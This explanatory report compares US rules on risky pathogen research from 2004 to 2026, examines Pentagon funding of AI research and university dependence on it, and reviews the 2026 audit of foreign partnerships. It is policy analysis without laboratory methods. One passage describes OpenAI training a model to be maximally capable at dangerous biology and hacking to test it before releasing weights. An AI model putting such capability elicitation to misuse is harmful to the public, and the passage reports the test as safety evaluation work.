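| Fink report, 2004 (a proposal) | Any of seven kinds of experiment | University committee, with national advice on hard cases | Before the experiment | None unless the government adopted it |
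| Advisory board on H5N1, 2011–12 | Officials refer a paper | Journals and authors, after the board's advice | Before publication | None |
| Policies of 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 agents, one of seven effects, and a serious risk of misuse | Funding agency, after university review | Before funding and during the work | Agency can refuse or end funding |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Government, with exceptions by NIH | Before new funding; voluntary for current work | No new money |
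| HHS framework, 2017 | An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Funding agency, after a department panel's advice | Before funding | Agency can refuse or set conditions |
| 2024 policy | Listed agents and effects, or enhanced pandemic potential | Funding agency, with department approval for pandemic pathogens | Before funding and during the work | Agency can refuse or end funding |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | Funding agency, after the independent body's advice | Before funding and during the work | Outright ban on the worst category; agency can refuse the rest |

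### One proposal under each rule

Suppose a university virologist asks NIH for money to find out whether H5N1 from dairy cattle could become able to spread through the air between mammals. The question has some urgency because, according to GAO, the United States had 41 confirmed human cases linked to commercial dairy herds from 2024 to December 2025.

In 2005, peer reviewers would have judged the science and a university committee would have checked the laboratory's safety. Nobody would have had to ask about misuse until the virologist wrote a paper, and perhaps not even then. The policies of 2012 and 2014 listed both the virus and the expected effect, so the university would have reviewed the project and NIH could have approved it with a risk plan. During the pause, the virologist would have needed an exception.

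Under the 2017 framework, NIH would have sent the proposal to the HHS panel if the altered virus seemed likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people. The panel might have asked for a safer approach. Under the 2024 policy, the virologist would have had to raise the issue first, and HHS would still have made the main judgement.

The 2026 policy probably rules out the proposal as written, because the virologist aims to make the virus more transmissible and success could cause a pandemic. She could instead compare unaltered viruses already found in cows. If that work could still produce one of the seven outcomes, the independent body would have to review it, and in early December that body was not yet ready to do so.

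A second scientist wants to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug. The 2012 policy would not have applied, since the bacterium was not among the 15 agents it listed. Resistance to treatment is one of the outcomes in the 2026 policy, so the decision now depends on whether the work could seriously harm society. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about that, because tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it usually spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

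### Control before funding and control at publication

The H5N1 papers show how little a government can do once the results exist. The experiments were already finished, Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta, and editors and reviewers had read both papers. Withholding the details would have reduced the chance of somebody copying the work, but it would not have made the altered viruses in the laboratories safer. The board also had to choose between making the details available to everyone and limiting access through a system that didn't exist.

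Refusing to fund an experiment is simpler than restricting publication of its results. Nobody has a right to a grant, so officials can say no without censoring anyone. If the experiment is never done, it can't cause an accident, and the scientist may avoid spending years on results that nobody will publish.

Control before funding is limited because reviewers have to predict the results. A reviewer of the mousepox experiment, for example, could easily have seen only a plan for pest control. Later policies partly address this by requiring scientists to keep checking their work for risks and to report unexpected results. This depends on scientists recognising a dangerous result and being willing to stop a project that pays their laboratory's staff.

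Control at publication is therefore still useful when an experiment produces an unexpected result or when nobody reviewed it beforehand. But the 2026 policy leaves this control weak, because it only suggests that journals "should consider" their own procedures for potentially dangerous papers, and journals are free to ignore the suggestion. The policy gives officials more influence through the risk plan, which can require a scientist to tell a journal about the risks before submitting a paper and to limit what the team shares.

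Such a condition is hard to reconcile with the rule that officials should restrict unclassified research results only by classifying them. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary of the policy, says the government does not intend to impede researchers' ability to publish. Much will depend on the conditions agencies write into their awards.

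### Lists of agents and judgements about harm

A scientist can use a list to find out early and easily whether a rule applies, but the rule will not cover anything left off the list. Neither mousepox nor poliovirus was among the 15 agents listed in the 2012 policy, so it would not have applied to the mousepox and poliovirus experiments that had done most to start the debate that led to it.

The U.S. Government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from lists to an approach based on risk. The policy does make that shift for agents, but it still has a list of outcomes. The mousepox work would now fall under the policy if reviewers thought the result could seriously harm society, at least once the scientists saw that their virus could overcome immunity. The poliovirus synthesis might still fall outside the ban, because Wimmer's team copied a natural virus without making it more dangerous, and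 the strain belonged to a type that is still circulating, so they were not reviving an extinct virus.

Whether research is banned or reviewable depends on a judgement of whether the risk of a bad outcome is "substantial" or merely possible, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for either. An experiment has "the potential" for an outcome only if relevant experts judge that there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of it. Those experts often disagree, and the scientist seeking the funding makes the first assessment.

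Removing the list of agents doesn't necessarily bring more research under review. The 2017 framework also relied on judgement, and NIH referred four projects to the review panel in about seven years. The wording of the criteria for referral and the incentives of the person applying them matter at least as much as whether there is a list.

### How many projects the rules caught

NIH officials told GAO that between late 2017 and mid-2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list. Many of these projects ran for several years, so adding the annual figures would count them more than once. The figures include projects that used a listed agent whether or not anyone judged the research to be of concern.

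The suspension that followed the 2025 order affected far more projects than the HHS panel had. It stopped 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the dispute over the policy from the Chinese news site Huxiu. Some were studies of antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Officials only suspected the 40 of being dangerous, so the number reflects how widely they searched rather than how much dangerous research they found.

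Nobody outside the government can say how often reviewers refused or changed a project because of its risks. Agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services report some of this information to other officials but not to the public, and the Government Accountability Office recommended that they publish more. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, said it had never refused a pathogen project because of the risks. This could mean that its scientists propose only safe work, that they fix problems before the final decision, or that the review isn't strict.

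### Rules that miss dangerous work and rules that stop harmless work

People who want stricter rules argue that a single accident could kill millions, so a review that catches most dangerous projects is not good enough. They also doubt that the research is worth the risk. GAO interviewed eight experts, chosen to include both sides. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One of the doubters argued that companies develop these against natural threats, and that nobody knows whether a mutation found in a laboratory will ever appear in nature.

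None of the publications in GAO's review identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. One of the eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while another thought a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals were both possible. The lack of a confirmed case is some reassurance, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

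The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the broad categories of research in the new policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota centre that Osterholm directs. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead. According to Huxiu, the immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters that the policy was meant to scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

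The tuberculosis projects support the complaint about harmless work. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is a serious problem, and scientists can hardly study resistance without involving one of the seven outcomes. A policy that made them wait more than a year does harm even if it eventually lets every project continue. The government replies that its policy doesn't prohibit the development of vaccines and other essential medical products, and that reviewers should weigh those benefits. But the policy also describes the banned research as something nobody should do "in any circumstance", so it is unclear how much weight reviewers would give a likely vaccine.

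Although the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for tighter control of this research, he thought the policy was so unclear that officials could apply it either too loosely or too strictly. The text supports his view, because it allows agencies to fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review but defines the required risk plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research. The agencies will have to resolve this in their guidance.

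### Private and military money

The 2026 ban is a condition on federal money and does not make any experiment illegal. A university that takes federal life sciences funds must check all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it. Once a year, it must also report any privately funded work in the two gain-of-function categories to its main federal funder. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could count against it if it later applies for federal money.

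Other laws do apply to private laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who possesses certain dangerous agents and toxins, and it must approve some experiments in advance, including those that give an agent resistance to a useful drug. But the programme covers only listed agents and toxins, so a company working with an unlisted virus may face no federal review of this kind. GAO has recommended a single federal body to assess the total risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pandemic pathogens, but the government had not created one by December 2025.

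The 2026 policy applies to the Pentagon, all other federal funders and scientists in the government's own laboratories, whereas the 2017 framework governed only what HHS funded. Military research may still get different treatment in practice. If an agency considers a project critical to national security, and its benefits greater than its risks, it can ask for a review within 30 days. Defence and intelligence agencies can also give information to the review body, whose public reports will leave out anything that might compromise national security. Outsiders may therefore find it harder to check how strictly the body treats military projects than civilian ones, such as a university's work on tuberculosis.

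The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a committee sent to the full Senate in September 2025, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with the power to approve or block federal funding for high-risk research, whereas the review body in the 2026 policy can only make recommendations. The new board would control only federal money, and the White House accepts that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take a new law.

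## Pentagon grants for artificial intelligence

The rules on dangerous pathogens mostly leave out work that scientists do purely on computers, which includes nearly all research on artificial intelligence (AI). The US military has funded AI research since the 1960s.

### Early military money and the worry about it

The Pentagon helped to build academic computer science. Its research agency created the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and university departments could connect to it only if they had a Pentagon contract. Drawing on earlier work by Katz, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue in *The implicated scientist* that military patrons also affected the field's idea of intelligence. They write that researchers came to treat people as information processors who show intelligence by solving abstract puzzles, and that this approach suits military tasks such as recognising objects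 and speech. It does, but mathematicians and psychologists had their own reasons for liking puzzles, so it is hard to know how much military funding contributed.

In the late 1980s, a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, reported that the four main federal funders of computer science had increased their support from just over $50 million in 1976 to more than $500 million. According to The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*, the committee welcomed the growth but raised serious questions about the effect of the Pentagon's very large share. Science for the People (1988), a radical magazine, devoted much of an issue to the same concern about the sciences in general. The Pentagon still provided 44% of federal money for computer science in fiscal year 2024.

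Research on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, gives some evidence of how a sponsor like the Pentagon can influence a field. Widder and colleagues cite an earlier study, which two of them worked on, of how the Pentagon moved from patient funding to benchmarks, shared tests on which teams compare their scores. The change affected which topics scientists chose and how they worked and competed.

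### How Widder and colleagues studied the Pentagon's calls

Widder and colleagues collected 46,175 solicitations from grants.gov, the government's public database, to see what the Pentagon has asked AI researchers for. They selected the 9,292 from the Pentagon and kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. Most of the discarded files held budgets, worksheets or instructions, though a few contained details of the research officials wanted.

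The researchers used three computational tools to find documents worth reading closely. A searchable database let them look up words and filter the results by date or agency. A clustering program grouped solicitations whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, which identified programmes the Pentagon reissues regularly. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes by which words tended to occur together. The researchers chose the number of themes themselves and treat the model as an aid to judgement, not a measurement.

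They then read three series that the Pentagon classes as basic research: MURI, whose awards of October 2026 showed how officials select proposals; the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports individual academics; and the Minerva Research Initiative, which pays for social science. They also read a selection of DARPA's calls from 101 search results for "AI" between March 2010 and June 2023.

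### Battlefield aims in calls for basic research

The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship invited "blue sky" research. Its stated objectives also included developing revolutionary new capabilities for the Pentagon and training students "for the defense workforce". In describing one topic, officials suggested that brain research could lead to devices that connect soldiers with future AI systems.

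Other calls related more directly to combat. The Army Research Office asked historically black colleges and universities for research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and mentioned that it could help to target artillery. Another basic research programme, on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", offered its researchers a way to get more funding for applied work. In a call on AI for the Navy, officials asked for basic and applied research together and made little distinction between them.

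When a Pentagon call for grant proposals states its military purpose, professors can read it before applying. At Stanford in 1971, by contrast, officials kept the military descriptions of contracts in their own files. Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" still makes academics feel detached from war. If so, those academics are not taking the rest of the call seriously.

We can't tell from a reference to artillery what a researcher will do, though. Lidar also guides driverless cars and measures forests, and a general improvement to it would serve all these purposes. The officials who wrote the call may have mentioned artillery to explain their interest, much as officials did after the Mansfield Amendment.

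### "One small problem"

Widder and colleagues found that officials often justified new research by praising what an existing method had achieved, then pointing out that it didn't yet work under realistic conditions. The researchers call this the "one small problem" caveat.

In 2011, a topic in the Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) presented game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, as useful but limited because it described "emotionless geniuses" and not ordinary people. Ten years later, officials praised the "dramatic success" at chess and Go of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems.

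In March 2010 DARPA announced Mind's Eye, a programme to build a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles. The agency thought existing computer vision relied too heavily on statistics from test collections of images. It wanted a camera that could recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, learn what was normal for a particular place, and reason about things it hadn't seen. For example, if a person carried an object into a building and came out without it, the software should work out that the object was still inside.

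DARPA also wanted the camera to predict what people would do next. A diagram showed a boy carrying a box towards a soldier, with the prediction that the boy would hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real operation the soldier might respond to the boy with lethal force.

In September 2022, twelve years after Mind's Eye, DARPA was still asking for software that could recognise objects and analyse activity in video. Its new programme, ECOLE, put a human analyst back into the process to work with the software and help it learn. The need for human feedback had become the problem that justified more research.

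Most research funders could write a similar history, because they pay scientists to work on unsolved problems. A cancer charity might also praise a treatment, list its failures and ask for proposals. Military officials influence the research by choosing which failures to list, such as a camera's inability to tell when a vehicle is approaching a checkpoint, which a hospital would have no reason to raise.

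### From distrust of deep learning to reliance on it

The Pentagon was slow to trust deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, which trains large networks of simple computing units on many examples. In calls for proposals from 2017 and 2018, officials complained of its "crippling fragility" and suggested that it needed too much data to control military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using it.

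From about 2020 the calls became much more confident. A MURI topic that year cited "the success of autonomous cars on US roads", although companies were still running them only in limited trials. The same topic also said that tiny changes in conditions could easily make deep learning fail. In 2021 officials predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. They gave no evidence, although the forecast now looks cautious.

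AI also spread into topics that were originally about other subjects. In 2016 the neuroscience section of the Vannevar Bush call covered soldiers who were short of sleep or overloaded with data, and devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years officials mostly wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI, and they wanted the devices to link soldiers to AI systems. In successive versions of a 2013 Minerva call, the social science phrase "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm.

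These changes fit the idea of mutual enlistment, but they also show that the Pentagon followed researchers as much as it led them. New techniques appeared in its grant calls shortly after they became prominent in academic research. Its officials barred deep learning from some grants while other researchers were rapidly adopting it, which counts against the claim that the Pentagon set the direction of modern AI. There is stronger evidence that the Pentagon changed what academics used deep learning for.

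### What the calls can't show

Solicitations show what officials hoped to buy, but Widder and colleagues did not examine which proposals won, what the winners did with the money or what they published. Some winners may have claimed a military purpose only to get the money. Oreskes thought oceanographers more often hid a real military purpose than invented a false one, but nobody has shown whether that is true of AI researchers.

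The study is also openly interpretive. Its authors aimed to find revealing passages rather than count them, and they call the result "indicative", so they can't say what share of basic research calls mention combat. The acknowledgements make their own views clear. They thank Carnegie Mellon for its "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" and credit it with inspiring much of the paper. Gururaja also discloses that military money partly supported his work, though not this project.

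The largest gap is the lack of a matching set of calls for proposals from a civilian funder, the National Science Foundation. Without it, it is hard to tell which features are specific to military funding and which are common to all funders. Military and civilian funders sometimes want the same research. In 2019, DARPA and the foundation jointly supported work on energy-efficient machine-learning hardware that could learn from new data in real time.

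A better test would compare the papers of Pentagon grant winners with those of similar researchers funded by other sources, as economists have done for clean energy. The results of those clean energy studies suggest that a DARPA call for a smart camera redirects researchers more than a Vannevar Bush fellowship does, although both use military language.

### Carnegie Mellon's dependence on the Pentagon

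Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh is a leading university for AI and among the most dependent on military money. PublicSource, a local nonprofit newsroom, reported in February 2024 that nearly $200 million of the $466 million the university spent on research in fiscal year 2022 came from the Pentagon. That is about 43%, close to the 42% that Widder and colleagues cite from a March 2023 university presentation.

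Most of this money goes to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development centre that the university runs for the Pentagon, rather than to professors in ordinary departments. The institute's staff work on cybersecurity and on ways to build reliable AI systems. PublicSource found at least 22 active Pentagon contracts, together worth about $1.1 billion over their whole term, and at least 89 active grants worth about $121 million. More than $1 billion of the total was for the institute, and all the other awards came to no more than about $220 million.

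In June 2025 the Pentagon renewed Carnegie Mellon University's contract to run the Software Engineering Institute, one of the Pentagon's two federally funded research and development centres affiliated with a university, according to the university's *SEI Secures 5-year Contract Renewal* (2025). The Air Force awarded the new contract, which is worth up to $1.5 billion and runs until June 2030, without competition, as ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D* reported.

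More recent figures suggest that the dependence has not fallen much. The institute received $148.8 million in fiscal year 2024, according to Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication. Carnegie Mellon University reports that its sponsored research grew by $33.5 million, or 6.5%, in fiscal year 2025, which implies a total of about $515 million in 2024. The institute would then have accounted for nearly 30% of that total, before counting any Pentagon grants to the rest of the university. It was also one of the main sources of the growth in 2025, although it later cut jobs and the university's president warned of a marked decline in new federal awards.

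Carnegie Mellon's publication rules, which date from 1988, normally require research in its academic departments to be free of restrictions on publishing. Restricted work can go to "semi-autonomous units" or, by exception, to a department. The policy resembles the settlements that followed the protests of the 1960s, when, as The Nation notes, several universities set up or enlarged separate centres to keep classified research away from campus life. It protects openness in the departments but does not address the purpose of the research.

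The university's spokesperson, Peter Kerwin, told PublicSource that it does no weapons research and that its faculty choose whether to seek military money. Some awards support his description of the work as partly medical, including $5.4 million for delivering trauma care autonomously on the battlefield and $8.6 million for artificial lung support. Another award, of more than $13 million, was for tools that recognise threats and could increase a soldier's "lethality and survivability". That work falls outside weapons research only under a narrow definition of a weapon, like the one that excluded the Crusher vehicle.

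The Pentagon seems to have had little direct success in training a defence workforce there. Fewer than 1% of employed graduates from 2020 to 2023 took a first job in the defence industry, according to the university's survey. The figure wouldn't include graduates who joined a technology company and then worked on one of its military contracts.

### Why Benjamin Kuipers refused

Benjamin Kuipers is probably the best-known AI researcher to have refused military funding on principle. He obtained conscientious objector status as a student during the Vietnam War, and in 1975 he joined the Quakers, a Christian denomination with a long pacifist tradition. He made his decision about funding a few years later, according to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*.

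For his doctorate at MIT, Kuipers designed a "cognitive map", a way for a robot to represent the space around it using data from its own sensors. DARPA paid for another year of research. When he looked for funding for the next stage, he found that the only likely sponsors wanted the technology for cruise missiles, and he decided never to take military money again.

Kuipers refused military funding even for harmless projects. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that virtuous research with military funding certainly exists. But he saw his refusal as a "testimony", which "has to be clear and visible to be useful". Someone who accepts only some military grants may judge individual grants better, but outsiders will find it harder to see what she stands for.

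This makes his position hard to rebut with the usual reply that somebody else will do the work. He did not want his own work to contribute to cruise missiles, and he wanted colleagues to notice. He did not claim that refusing would stop the missiles, so his refusal would still have been consistent if they had arrived on schedule.

Refusing military funding meant giving up a line of research, but it did not end his career. He moved to other problems in common-sense reasoning that civilian sponsors would fund, and supervised 32 doctoral students at the University of Texas and five at the University of Michigan. His success is weak evidence that others could do the same, since researchers who refused the money and then ran out of funding are much less likely to be profiled in magazines.

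Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, also avoids the Pentagon's money. He would rather invent technologies he hopes people will use than ones he hopes they never need. But he doesn't want the university to restrict military funding, because other research can do harm too. He prefers to teach students to judge projects for themselves, and has taught a course on ethics in technology for 30 years.

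### Why other researchers accept

Nourbakhsh told PublicSource that many of his colleagues can't easily follow his example. Faculty members have to find their own research money, so turning down a large funder may mean having no project. He also said some see defence research as a patriotic duty.

Emelia Probasco, a veteran at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that Pentagon money for universities often supports health care, cybersecurity and office systems far removed from weapons. She also thought that the world might be much worse if universities took no part, and that a democracy benefits from people who disagree loudly and publish their evidence. Her point about openness applies better to Carnegie Mellon's departments than to its restricted units.

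Some supporters of taking part see refusal as irresponsible. After a campaign by its employees, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to detect objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of its 85,000 employees had signed a petition against building "warfare technology". An article from CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank on national security, argued that the armed forces would inevitably adopt AI and needed talented researchers to help them stay within ethical limits.

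Later events partly support each side. Google's withdrawal did not stop Project Maven, and Palantir, a military contractor, became its main supplier. But Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit the campaign with slowing Google's return to military business. The case for giving advice from inside also depends on having some influence over decisions, which an engineer building the targeting software may have but a professor with a grant for network optimisation probably doesn't.

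The protesters may not have been typical of their profession. Gupta (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, summarises a survey: most of the AI professionals surveyed felt positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon. Their willingness varied with the kind of work and their experience of military funding.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia reject the idea that only people who build weapons are responsible for them. They borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg to describe somebody who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it. They want AI researchers to seek civilian grants, but recognise that a tenured professor can refuse military funding more easily than a student from abroad. They suggest that people who can't avoid such funding examine how their research serves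 the military and look for collective ways to "sabotage" that use. This last suggestion is hard to reconcile with accepting a grant in good faith, a problem that an open refusal like Kuipers's avoids.

### Computer vision and surveillance patents

A 2025 *Nature* study by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that AI work with less military money leads to fewer harmful applications, as it should if sponsors determine how people use research. They examined more than 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

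The researchers also closely examined a random sample of 100 papers and patents. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, including their bodies, their everyday activities, and the homes, streets and offices they use. Authors often called people "objects", which made the purpose harder to recognise.

These findings are strong evidence of what computer vision researchers study, but weaker evidence of harm. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid them, and that also counts as extracting data about people. A patent shows that somebody saw a possible use and wanted to own it, but it doesn't show that anyone built the system. Some of the fivefold rise must also come from the growth of the field.

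The study ranked institutions by the surveillance patents that followed from their research. Microsoft came first, followed by Carnegie Mellon and MIT, according to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works. The University of Illinois and the Chinese University of Hong Kong completed the top five. Carnegie Mellon and MIT have very large Pentagon contracts, so a critic of military funding would expect them to rank high, but Microsoft is a company, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong is unlikely to owe its place to the Pentagon.

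The ranking is by institution, not by funder, so it can't separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the institution's size. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT publish a lot of computer vision research of all kinds. A fair test would compare how often papers with Pentagon funding and similar papers without it end up in surveillance patents. The results do show that extensive surveillance research can develop without a single military patron. Police forces, advertisers and shopkeepers also want to know where people are and what they are doing.

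### The move to companies

Companies now do much of the leading work in AI. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, points out that this reverses the pattern of earlier military technologies, which the government paid for and companies later adapted. Industry pays for most AI development, for civilian customers, and the Pentagon has to persuade companies to sell to it. Bowne found that AI firms generally liked the Pentagon as a customer but disliked its contracting rules.

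Universities still train many of the people who work in industry. In 2023 American computer science departments awarded 1,883 doctorates, and 870 of the graduates went into industry, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. According to the same article, of eight computing technologies that each became worth more than $1 billion, only relational databases clearly began in industrial research. Computing companies are therefore building on decades of federal funding, much of it from the Pentagon.

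Large technology companies also influence university research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) analyses about 49,800 AI papers. Papers funded by the largest technology companies make up a shrinking share of papers at top conferences, but other researchers increasingly cite them. A funder can therefore become more influential while paying for a smaller share of the papers. The same could be true of the Pentagon, so its share of the budget isn't a complete measure of its influence.

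As AI research has moved into industry, so has military funding. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia report that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related awards rose 16-fold between 2022 and 2023, to $4.3 billion. Widder and colleagues cite a near tripling of spending. The increases presumably differ because potential value is the most a contract could be worth, including work the Pentagon may never order.

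Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, tried to measure how many companies in the field have military customers. They listed the sponsors of three major computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024 and removed universities, publishers and other bodies that don't build the technology, which left 469 companies and research institutes. They then checked each organisation's website, searched the web, and compared the names with six databases of arms and surveillance companies. They found documented military or surveillance ties for 44%, and about 30% of those did not disclose the ties themselves.

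The count is a poor measure of how deep the ties are, because it includes conglomerates for which military or surveillance work is a small part of the business. It also does not show that sponsorship changed any research. Sponsors of the European conference in 2020 each paid between £5,000 and £17,500, enough to help with recruiting but far too little to redirect a laboratory. The count is more useful to an academic deciding whose money to take. A researcher who turns down a Pentagon grant and accepts one from a technology company may still be helping a military supplier, and may have no solicitation from which she could learn this.

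### Who decides whether an AI result is too risky to publish

A professor with a Pentagon grant for fundamental research can normally publish the results, whereas an AI company can keep its employees' results secret for almost any reason. As research moves from universities to companies, companies make more of the decisions about what is published.

Conferences retain some control because AI researchers mostly publish there. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to discuss the harm their work might cause, and it later replaced this with a checklist. In 2025, a technical reviewer with ethical concerns about a paper could refer it to ethics reviewers. They advised the organisers, who could ask for changes or reject the paper. The conference's code of ethics also excludes research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

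That exclusion would affect very little of the university research the Pentagon funds. A paper on recognising actions in video has a general scientific goal, even if DARPA funds it to build a military camera. Reviewers also depend on the authors' descriptions, and they may miss a surveillance use in a paper that calls people "objects". Rejection often comes too late anyway, since many authors put their papers online before the conference reviews them.

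At a 2026 workshop of ICLR, another major AI conference, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia presented their case for refusing military money.

Companies have developed a different method, staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce spam and false news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave others time to study the risk, but it could not have contained a dangerous system for long, because other groups could build similar ones.

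In 2025 and 2026 the leading American companies mostly kept their strongest models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. This let the companies block dangerous requests and close accounts. A company loses that control if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can copy them. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version was below the risk level at which its own policy required stronger safeguards. Outside experts commented on the method, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and decided to publish.

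Safety is also hard to separate from business in these decisions. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. AI companies don't have to disclose internal disagreements about a release. By contrast, when the US biosecurity board disagreed about publishing Ron Fouchier's flu paper, the public learned how the vote had split and heard from a member who had opposed publication.

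## The Pentagon's 2026 audit of universities' foreign partners

A funder can influence research by limiting whom a scientist may work with, even if it doesn't choose the topic or control the paper. A physicist who can no longer use the laboratory that grows the best crystals has to find another source, learn to grow them or study something else. The Pentagon's main rule of this kind bars researchers on work it funds from collaborating with foreign institutions named on the Section 1286 list. In 2026 the Pentagon also used the list to make 30 American universities review their foreign partnerships.

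### How the list grew and what it forbids

The list takes its name from a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The American Council on Education helped officials draw up the first version during President Trump's first term, according to Hollingsworth's *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships* (2026). The list was first released publicly on 30 June 2023, along with a guide for judging the risks of research proposals, according to Department of Defense slides.

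Congress added a funding ban in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 and extended it the following year. The Pentagon may not pay a university for fundamental research done in collaboration with a listed institution or its employees. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for a particular award if that serves national security. The Pentagon also forbids the use of equipment from a listed institution.

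AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2024) describes a House of Representatives proposal to cut off all Pentagon money to any university that kept a contract with an entity "of concern" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a waiver. Another House proposal would have barred lead scientists on sensitive projects from taking paid work for such entities for ten years afterwards. Congress adopted neither, so the ban covers the funded project but not the university's other partnerships.

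The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, released in July 2026, names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, more than 25 of them newly added. Many are plainly military, such as China's Naval Submarine Academy, but others include Moscow State University, a Russian marine biology centre and Fudan University in Shanghai. The entry for Fudan covers every department, while the one for Central South University in China covers only a defence laboratory that studies strong, light materials.

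The Pentagon says it has confirmed that all 130 institutions on its list do things that make misuse of American-funded research more likely. The list gives no reasons for individual entries, so outsiders can't check why Fudan is on it.

Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, describes Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong as three of China's most prominent civilian research universities. The lawyer Nazak Nikakhtar told Kharon that the government tends to start with "easily defensible targets" when it first uses a power like this (*Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar Quoted by Kharon Regarding Updates to Pentagon's Section 1286*, 2026).

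The list may grow again. In October, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Pentagon to add more institutions and talent programmes, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). His bill, the SIRA Act, would apply a similar ban to research money from every federal agency.

### Two overseers and 27,000 awards

In May 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general completed a report on how well the department protected academic research from foreign influence. Its main findings became public in April 2026, when the defence technology news site C4ISRNET (2026) described a redacted copy. The Pentagon had two people overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards and had not asked for more staff. About 80% of the Air Force funding transactions that the inspectors sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic foreign ties.

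The Air Force and DARPA had also skipped required yearly checks for "malign" talent programmes, which reward scientists for acts such as giving unpublished results to a foreign government.

When C4ISRNET asked about staffing, a Pentagon official pointed to a January 2026 memorandum. The memorandum directed the Pentagon's digital and AI office to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring", and ordered a shared database of risk reviews. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* adds that officials would make more annual spot checks.

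Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants tighter safeguards, thinks AI should compare the organisations on disclosure forms with a list of blacklisted bodies. It could do this for 27,000 awards far faster than two people can. But it can't check a form that is missing from the file, so it won't fix the Air Force's problem by itself.

Judging what a foreign tie means is harder. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities warned that programs trained on publication records may mistake a shared byline for shared data, or an old link for a current one. If a program wrongly flagged even 2% of 27,000 awards, people would have to sort out 540 false alarms. David Cattler, who used to run the Pentagon's agency for security clearances, was more enthusiastic about the tools but also wanted human analysts to assess context and intent.

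The Pentagon said its tools would support human reviewers, but it would not reveal the criteria or how it weighs them. This secrecy makes the checks harder to evade, but also makes it harder for a scientist to find out why the software flagged her and correct a mistake.

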